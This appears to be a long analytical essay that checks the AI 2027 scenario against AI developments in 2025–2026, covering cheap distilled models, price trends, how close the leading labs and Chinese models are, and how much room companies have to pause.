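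thezvi agrees with the direction but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a complete AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes that a small change in an exponential trend moves the predicted date a long way. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying. One answer is that the companies' statements were mostly surveys and selected examples, which the forecasters had good reason to discount.

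Company leaders sound increasingly sure that AI has begun to speed up its own development. While METR was still working inside Anthropic, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases and that he expected more acceleration over the next year. Neither Google nor OpenAI has had an outside review like METR's, so their speed-ups could be anywhere from well below Agent-1's to above Anthropic's.

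## Cheap models as counterparts of Agent-1-mini

In AI 2027, OpenBrain pulls ahead again in late 2026 by releasing Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier to fine-tune (train further for a particular use).

Real companies reached Agent-1-mini's price. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, costs between a tenth and a fiftieth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6 did in February, and it scores higher on at least one difficult test. Nobody has shown that it can match Opus 4.6 on long programming jobs. Several companies released cheap models within weeks of one another, so none gained a large lead from them.

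### How a small model catches up with a large one

A model is cheap to use if it does little computing per token and needs few tokens per task. Developers have several ways to achieve this without making the model much less capable, and they usually combine them.

One is distillation, which strictly means training the small model to copy the probabilities that a large model gives to every possible next token. Outsiders normally can't see these probabilities. People also use the word more loosely for training on text that the large model wrote. This works well because the small model is given a good solution to each problem and doesn't have to find one by trial and error.

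DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to train several smaller open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
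| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The medium model uses a fifth as many parameters per token as R1 and scores about 70% as high on both tests. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA Diamond, however, so the medium model's margin over guessing on that test is only about half of R1's.

Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 15 trillion DeepSeek used to pre-train it. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep them all. Factual knowledge seems to suffer most. Voters in blind comparisons preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse than its larger ones on tests of factual recall.

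Better training data also helps. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also used some distillation, so data quality doesn't explain the whole result. Reinforcement learning adds skills that distillation doesn't, and a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many settings.

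Developers can also make the network sparse with a "mixture of experts", which divides it into parts and sends each token through only a few of them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that among open-weight models, sparse models usually gave the best value at moderate and high accuracy, while ordinary dense models did at the lowest accuracy. The sparse models were often newer and may have had other improvements, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

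DeepSeek has confirmed that it uses both distillation and sparse networks. OpenAI and Anthropic reveal much less about their closed models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits models that work through tasks more directly, faster software, and better use of hardware and context, but does not mention distillation. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives the model's prices and uses but not how the company made it. Distillation probably helps explain both companies' small models, but this is an inference.

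Some price cuts involve no new model at all. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest model, by 80%, only three weeks after launching it. OpenAI attributes the cut to efficiency, but the two gains it quantifies are a 20% reduction in the cost of serving GPT-5.6 and a 15% increase in the efficiency of generating tokens. Even if these are entirely separate, together they reduce the cost by about 30%:

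1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.30

Other improvements may account for some of the rest. Competition probably does too, since Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheap Chinese open-weight models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

### Small models that matched older large ones

Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, is the clearest counterpart of Agent-1-mini. It scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, against 72.7% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4, according to Greenbot's *Anthropic’s new Claude Haiku 4.5 hits GPT-5-level coding*. Sonnet 4 was only five months older. Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* gives Haiku's price as $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a third of Sonnet 4's $3 and $15.

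OpenAI claims much more for GPT-5.6 Luna. It says Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, or about 17 times cheaper. It also says Luna beats Anthropic's Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at nearly 99% lower cost. OpenAI chose that test, and Fable 5 was less than two months old, so the second claim is better evidence that a single benchmark can overstate a small model's ability than that Luna matches Fable 5 in general.

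Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports an even more extreme comparison from Epoch AI, which estimates that o3 needed about $0.30 per question to score 81% on GPQA Diamond, while Luna needed $0.0004. At Luna's price, $0.0004 buys at most about 350 output tokens, or roughly 250 words, so Luna was cheap partly because it needed very little reasoning.

| Cheaper model | Older model | Time between them | Saving | Comparison |
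|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 months | 3 times cheaper per token | 73.3% and 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | leading models of mid-2025 | about 12 months | 17 times cheaper per task | "comparable", according to OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | o3 | about 15 months | 725 times cheaper per question | both 81% on GPQA Diamond |

(Pplware counts nearly 18 months in the last case because it dates o3 to January 2025. OpenAI released the model that April.)

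OpenAI then replaced Luna within three months, releasing GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) lists the new model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The mid-priced GPT-6 Sol came out the same day at $2 and $10, a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, which had been released 19 days earlier.

### Price per token and cost per finished task

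A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. If someone can check the results at no cost and retry until one is right, then on average

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose that a small model costs a tenth as much per token as a large one, uses twice as many tokens per attempt, and succeeds half as often. Each finished task then costs 0.1 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 times as much as with the large model. In real work, a person often has to check the results, which adds to the cost of each failure.

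A model with more expensive tokens can also cost less to use if it needs fewer of them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* found that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million that December. The cost fell by a factor of three, even though GPT-5.2's tokens were nearly three times as expensive.

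Greg Brockman of OpenAI told reporters at Astra's launch that pricing tokens "doesn't make any sense" and that customers should look at the price of a completed task, according to CloudZero. He had an interest in saying so, because Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The evidence supports him on coding tasks. Willison quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis as finding that Astra cost about the same as Sol on these tasks and scored slightly higher.

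On general tests, Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost about 75% more per task than Sol, according to MindStudio. Astra used only 10% fewer output tokens on these tests, so at 2.5 times Sol's price it would have cost 125% more. The discrepancy is probably because Artificial Analysis used Sol's normal price of $5 and $30, not OpenAI's promotional price of $4 and $20. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says the promotion would last until at least 21 November.

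### How quickly a tenfold fall should come

Researchers' estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They take the cheapest model that can reach the score at each date and count the tokens it uses. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost falls by 66% a quarter when a score is first reached and by 32% a quarter two years later.

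Gundlach and colleagues also measured the cost of running whole benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025, and found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models. They attribute about a threefold fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a much slower decline, with the price per token of a given level of ability falling by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. His index averages over all the benchmarked models on sale, while Epoch AI and Gundlach follow only the cheapest models at a given level of ability. Sellers rarely cut the prices of existing models, and nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price.

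The time needed for a tenfold fall follows from each rate:

months = 12 × log(10) ÷ log(yearly factor)

| Estimate | Rate of fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, newly reached scores | 66% a quarter | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, average | 13-fold a year | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold a year | 12–17 months |
| Zhu, per token | 40% a year | 4.5 years |

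AI 2027 puts eight to eleven months between the releases of Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini. A buyer should therefore expect roughly the saving in the scenario if they always switch to the cheapest adequate model, but not if they keep using the same one.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it fell. He had token counts from only one date, in the summer of 2026, so he applied them to every earlier month. The price rose in some of his three series and fell in others. He withdrew the per-task result in an earlier version of his paper, and he notes that his data include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs. His result therefore doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate.

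Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A company that always buys the best model may therefore not notice that AI is getting cheaper.

### A tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6's standard price was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so a real counterpart of Agent-1-mini should cost at most a tenth as much, or $0.50 and $2.50.

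| Model | Input price | Output price | Output price relative to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 2/5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts over 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | $2.50 | 1/10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | 1/21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, shorter prompts, and GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 1/50 |

Among models at this price, Haiku 5.5 has the best claim to match Opus 4.6. It scored 57.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, using tools such as web search, according to Webmasto's *Claude Haiku 5.5 tanıtıldı, fiyatı Haiku 4.5'in onda birine indi*. Anthropic had reported about 53% for Opus 4.6. Both scores come from Anthropic, and the test setups may have differed, but the small model seems to have caught up in eight months, at least at researching and answering hard questions.

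Haiku 5.5 seems weaker at long programming jobs, which are what Agent-1 is for. Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 for complex coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Haiku 5.5 scored 39.2% at its highest effort setting, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6%. Webmasto reports that Haiku scored about 20% at its default setting. Opus 4.6 has no published score on that version of the test.

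The price limits are also tighter for long jobs. With short prompts, Haiku 5.5 could use five times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 and still cost a tenth as much. It has no such margin with prompts of over 100,000 tokens, which an agent working for hours on a large codebase will often send.

About 90% of requests to Haiku 4.5 were short enough to qualify for Haiku 5.5's 90% price cut, and the rest would get a 50% cut. Averaged over requests, the saving would be 86%, but Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reports that Anthropic puts the actual saving at around 75%. The actual saving is lower because long prompts account for a larger share of the bill than of requests, and because the new model divides the same text into slightly more tokens.

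Cheap models easily met the scenario's price target for questions and short tasks, but they haven't been shown to meet it for long agentic work. For that work, Sonnet 5.5 is a safer replacement for Opus 4.6 than Haiku 5.5, which it beat on every test in the launch comparison. However, Sonnet 5.5 costs two-fifths as much as Opus 4.6, and the scenario's target is a tenth.

The target is even harder to meet if Agent-1's counterpart is Fable 5, which went on sale in June at $10 and $50. At Epoch AI's average rate, a model that matches it at a tenth of the cost would arrive around May 2027.

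### Accusations of copying

Distillation also lets a company learn from a competitor's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. *The AI Loophole*, a blog post about the accusation, mentions more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times the amount needed to distil R1.

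Later in the year, the director of the White House's science office accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Fable 5. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, he offered no public proof. Moonshot replied that K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, and that this was too little time to train a leading model.

That is a good answer to the charge that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's outputs, but a weaker one to the charge that it used some of them, because a company can add a few billion tokens of a rival's answers late in training. Some users found that the two models gave similar answers, but this is weak evidence that K3 was trained on Fable 5's outputs, since the web has a lot of text written by Claude and other models.

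Even if all the accusations are true, distillation mainly helps a company catch up. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power.

### Timing, price and the effect on the market

Cheap models arrived earlier than in AI 2027. Haiku 4.5 matched a recent larger model a year before Agent-1-mini is due, though it still cost a third as much as the larger model. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Luna cost less than a tenth as much as Opus 4.6. The scenario's price forecast was therefore about right or slightly conservative, depending on how reliable the small models' scores are.

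AI 2027 was wrong about the market effect of a cheap model. In the scenario, Agent-1-mini "blows the competition out of the water", but no real model did that by being cheap. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. In October, Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 at the same price for short prompts as GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had released 15 days earlier.

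Fine-tuning gave no leading company an advantage either. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and Gundlach and colleagues found that by November 2025 such models already offered the best value on GPQA Diamond at low and medium cost. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models.

OpenBrain can profit from a cheap model because its rivals are three to nine months behind and have nothing as good to sell. Real companies had much less time before prices fell. At the rate Epoch AI found for newly reached scores, an ability that costs a dollar when it first appears costs about 12 cents six months later, whoever sells it. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but did not test, that the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra for its scarcity until competitors catch up.

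## How close the leading companies were

No real company had OpenBrain's lead of 3–9 months. From the summer of 2025, the two best American companies were rarely more than two or three months apart on a broad measure of ability, and which of them led kept changing. AI 2027's forecast for China was more accurate. It places the leading Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026, and by most measurements the best Chinese models were three to seven months behind.

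### Seventeen changes of leader

OpenAI once had a lead like OpenBrain's. GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until the end of June 2026, the lead changed 17 times. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

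Some of the 17 changes were between models from the same company. In Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026, first place among models on general sale went from GPT-5 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, then to GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.3-Codex and then Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead in February, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 in April. OpenAI replaced its own model in two of these six changes, and Google was the only other company to lead.

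Some of the changes are too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5, but the confidence interval around each score is about ten points wide. Epoch AI also recalculates all the scores when it adds new results, so old scores can change. In the December 2025 edition, Gemini 3 Pro still led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, so which model led at the end of 2025 depends on the edition used.

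Since April 2024 the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI, or 1.25 points a month. A gap in points can therefore be turned into a rough lead in time:

lead in months = difference in ECI ÷ 1.25

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 was about two months behind it, Gemini 2.5 Pro was two and a half months behind, and Claude Opus 4.1 was four months behind. The gaps were smaller when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.3 months behind, Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.6, and Meta's Muse Spark was 2.5. OpenAI's lead was widest on these launch days because its rivals had not yet responded with new models. Google led by almost three months when it launched Gemini 3 Pro, and lost the lead 23 days later.

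### Different leaders on different measures

In its February 2026 review, the AI Futures Project conceded that the race was closer than it had predicted. It estimated the leading American company's advantage at 0–2 months but did not name the company. One reader commented that no company could be called the leader any more, because each had focused on different things and was ahead in different areas, and asked how the team could grade its forecast without naming the leader.

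The objection is a good one, as a few comparisons from the same half-year show.

| Measure | Date | Leader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | December 2025 | Google or OpenAI | ECI, depending on the edition |
| Software repair | December 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Revenue | December 2025 | OpenAI | about $20 billion a year |
| General ability | April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 158.2 on the ECI |
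| Long programming tasks | April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours |
| Hacking | April 2026 | Anthropic or OpenAI | AISI saw some of its largest jumps in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 |
| Mathematics | May 2026 | OpenAI | disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture |

(Revenue here means that of companies that mainly sell AI. Google's and Meta's income comes mostly from advertising.)

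The estimate of 0–2 months can still be roughly right, because it only requires the top two companies to be close on a broad measure, whichever is ahead. They were usually close on the ECI.

A broad measure may be the wrong one for this comparison, though. OpenBrain's lead matters in AI 2027 because its models are so good at helping with AI research, and a company could be second or third on the ECI and still have the most useful model for its own researchers. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. Anthropic led in none of the six changes listed above, yet it had the best model for repairing software.

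### How long rivals took to match GPT-5

In AI 2027, several competing public models match or exceed Agent-0 by early 2026, and one of them is open-weight. If GPT-5 stands for Agent-0, this is easy to check with Epoch AI's index, which is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows when other companies released a model at or very near that score.

| Company | Model and release date | ECI | Months after GPT-5 |
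|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 6.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 8.0 |
| Moonshot (open-weight) | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 8.4 |

xAI had come close before GPT-5 existed, with 147.4 for Grok 4 in July 2025.

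The prediction was nearly right. Google and Anthropic matched GPT-5 in time, even without counting Opus 4.5, which scored a tenth of a point lower. The open-weight model was a few weeks late if "early 2026" ends in March. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, had scored 148.2 in January, close enough that the difference could be measurement error. Choosing Opus 4.5 as Agent-0 would hardly change the scores other companies had to match, although METR measured a much longer time horizon for it than for GPT-5.

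The last column looks like strong support for OpenBrain's lead, since every figure lies between three and nine months. But it measures how long each rival took to release something, and companies release models in large steps. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 3.5 points, nearly three months of ordinary progress. Google's previous flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 146.7 in June. If Google improved at a steady rate over the 154 days between the two releases, it reached 150 after

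(150 − 146.7) ÷ (153.5 − 146.7) × 154 days ≈ 75 days

That is the end of August, about three weeks after GPT-5 came out. Google's real progress was surely less smooth, and OpenAI had GPT-5 before releasing it, so three weeks is only an illustration of how a company can take more than three months to respond to a rival's model without being three months behind.

When rivals catch up in AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 and is clearly ahead again. In reality, OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2, which only roughly matched it.

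### China and the open-weight models

DeepCent, AI 2027's fictional Chinese company, is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026. Several organisations have published lags that sound comparable.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCent behind OpenBrain, in AI 2027 | mid-2026 | about 6 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
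| Open-weight models behind closed ones, ECI | to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, ECI | from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 behind closed models, hacking | June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 behind closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lags differ partly because "Chinese" and "open-weight" are different groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open-weight and American, while customers can use Alibaba's Qwen3-Max only through Alibaba's own service. Epoch AI's three-month figure and the later four-month one cover open-weight models from any country. The two groups now overlap considerably, since the strongest open-weight models of 2026 were mostly Chinese. The lags also differ because Epoch AI's seven-month average goes back to 2023, when Chinese companies were further behind.

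The measured lag also depends on which skill is tested. The UK's AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short hacking tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On longer simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier in November 2025. AISI had measured lags of 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models, so the gap had narrowed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6–7 months behind on its hacking index.

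All of these lags measure the time since a closed model first reached the open model's current score, and leave out how far the best closed model has improved since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had reached 60 by the time GLM-5.2 did so. This probably also explains why Epoch AI's result for 2026 shows an average lag of four months but an average gap of eight points, which is more than six months of progress at 15 points a year.

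There are two reasons to think the true lag is longer than published estimates. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that evidence, a published lag of four months could be closer to eight.

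Release dates also don't show how long a company worked with a model before selling it. DeepSeek's R1 came out a month after OpenAI's o1, but Kokotajlo and Lifland, in *Footnotes* to the scenario, thought the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months. By the same reasoning, a Chinese model that matched Fable 5 four months after its launch would be more than seven months behind Anthropic's researchers, who began using Mythos Preview in February.

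AI 2027's forecast that China would be six months behind was therefore good, and if anything slightly generous to China. It was more wrong about the American companies. It put DeepCent no further behind OpenBrain than OpenBrain's American rivals were, but in reality three or four American companies were close together at the front, with the Chinese companies some distance behind.

### Why the scenario has one leader

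Lifland told AXRP that when he and Kokotajlo began the project in early 2024, OpenAI was probably ahead, and it seemed natural to assume this would last. (GPT-4 had then led for most of a year.) As publication approached, the team could see that several companies might end up close together. Adding a second leading company at that point would have meant rewriting every later part of the story, so they kept OpenBrain as the only leader.

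He thinks they could have foreseen the close race. In his view, OpenAI was ahead mostly because it started using much more computing power before anyone else. Someone who expected other companies to obtain similar amounts should also have expected the lead to shrink.

Much of the evidence that the leading companies were close comes from the AI 2027 team's own supplement. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 Google was using about 6% of the world's AI computing power to develop advanced AI, OpenAI 5%, Anthropic 4% and xAI 2%. The Google figure depends on his guess that the company devoted about 30% of its chips to this work, but none of the estimates suggest that OpenAI had a large advantage. He projected that at the end of 2027 the leading company, which he assumed for illustration was OpenAI, would have 20% and Google 16%.

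The story gives OpenBrain somewhat more. Around the start of 2027, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's computing power and the other American companies together have five times DeepCent's. If four companies shared the rest equally, OpenBrain would have 1.6 times as much as each of them. Dean expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, so the time a rival needs to make up that difference is

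12 × log(1.6) ÷ log(3.4) ≈ 4.6 months

So OpenBrain's lead of 3–9 months is about what its hardware would give it without any help from Agent-1. With Dean's projected shares for OpenAI and Google at the end of 2027, the same calculation gives a lead of only about two months.

Real hardware was spread out much as Lifland describes. In November 2026, the three largest datacenters in Epoch AI's data served three different leading companies, and the one with the most computing power had only 36% more than the one with the least. That supports his explanation, but it can't be a complete one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, while Anthropic's two known Amazon sites had about 670,000. Even if Anthropic rented a good deal more elsewhere, it probably had much less than OpenAI, yet it had the better coding model.

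xAI and Meta had the opposite problem. Epoch AI speculatively puts GPT-5's training run at 6.6×10^25 FLOP, less than a seventh of Grok 4's, yet Grok 4 scored lower. By Dean's estimate, Meta owned 13% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2024, though it used most of this for recommending posts and advertisements. It still needed until April 2026 to match GPT-5.

A company apparently needs a certain amount of hardware to compete at the frontier, and several companies had it. Above that level, methods seem to matter more than extra chips. Methods spread quickly because researchers change employers, companies publish some of their results, and anyone can study a rival's model once it is on sale. A lead based on better methods is therefore hard to keep. AI 2027 describes few ways for OpenBrain's methods to reach its rivals, apart from Chinese spying.

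### Whether a leader can pull away

How much a company can widen its lead by speeding up its research with AI depends on how long it has the better model to itself. Suppose that a rival gets an equally good model after a delay equal to the leader's present lead, and has no help from AI until then. The leader gains

extra lead = present lead × (overall speed-up − 1)

Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's overall progress 1.25 times as fast. At that rate, a nine-month lead would grow by a little over two months before the rival had a comparable model, and a two-month lead by two weeks. Real rivals also had good models of their own in the meantime, so the actual gain would be even smaller.

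Agent-2 doubles the overall pace, which by the same calculation would turn a two-month lead into a four-month one. Close competition in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the race would stay close with better models. If METR is right that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast by October 2026, the gap should already have begun to widen. There was no sign of this in the models on sale. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagships within nine days of one another in November, and their scores were very close. METR could still be right if the other companies had sped up too, or if Anthropic's gains were still in models it had not released.

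Lifland also told AXRP that in a close race, companies that don't trust one another might race harder, on top of the race with China. But he thinks power would be less likely to end up in one company's hands, because different companies would control different AIs and could check one another. However, if the government picked a favourite, used its models everywhere and did what its chief executive wanted, that company could probably crush competitors whose models were almost as good.

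### How much room there was to slow down

In the more hopeful of AI 2027's two endings, the leading company slows down for a few months to make its AI safer. Lifland told AXRP that the authors also tried to write a good ending in which two or three months were not enough, but they could not find one that seemed realistic because a longer delay required too much luck in international politics.

A real company had less time than that. At 15 ECI points a year, a two-month pause sets a company back 2.5 points, more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when GPT-5.5 launched. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 would have set it back less than half a point, too little to notice on the index. A company could therefore stop for weeks without losing much ground, but if it stopped for about three months it would probably fall behind two or three others.

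A company can survive falling behind. The leading model changed about every seven weeks, and the companies that lost first place generally regained it or kept selling their models. Falling behind becomes much more serious if the leading companies believe that the first to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead. A company that believes this has a reason to continue development even when it thinks everyone ought to stop.

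American companies could pause for longer if they all did so at once, because they would then lose ground mainly to China. The published lags suggest they could pause for perhaps four to seven months before the best Chinese models caught up. That estimate assumes China gets no help from the American models. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 early in 2027, which immediately eliminates most of OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent.
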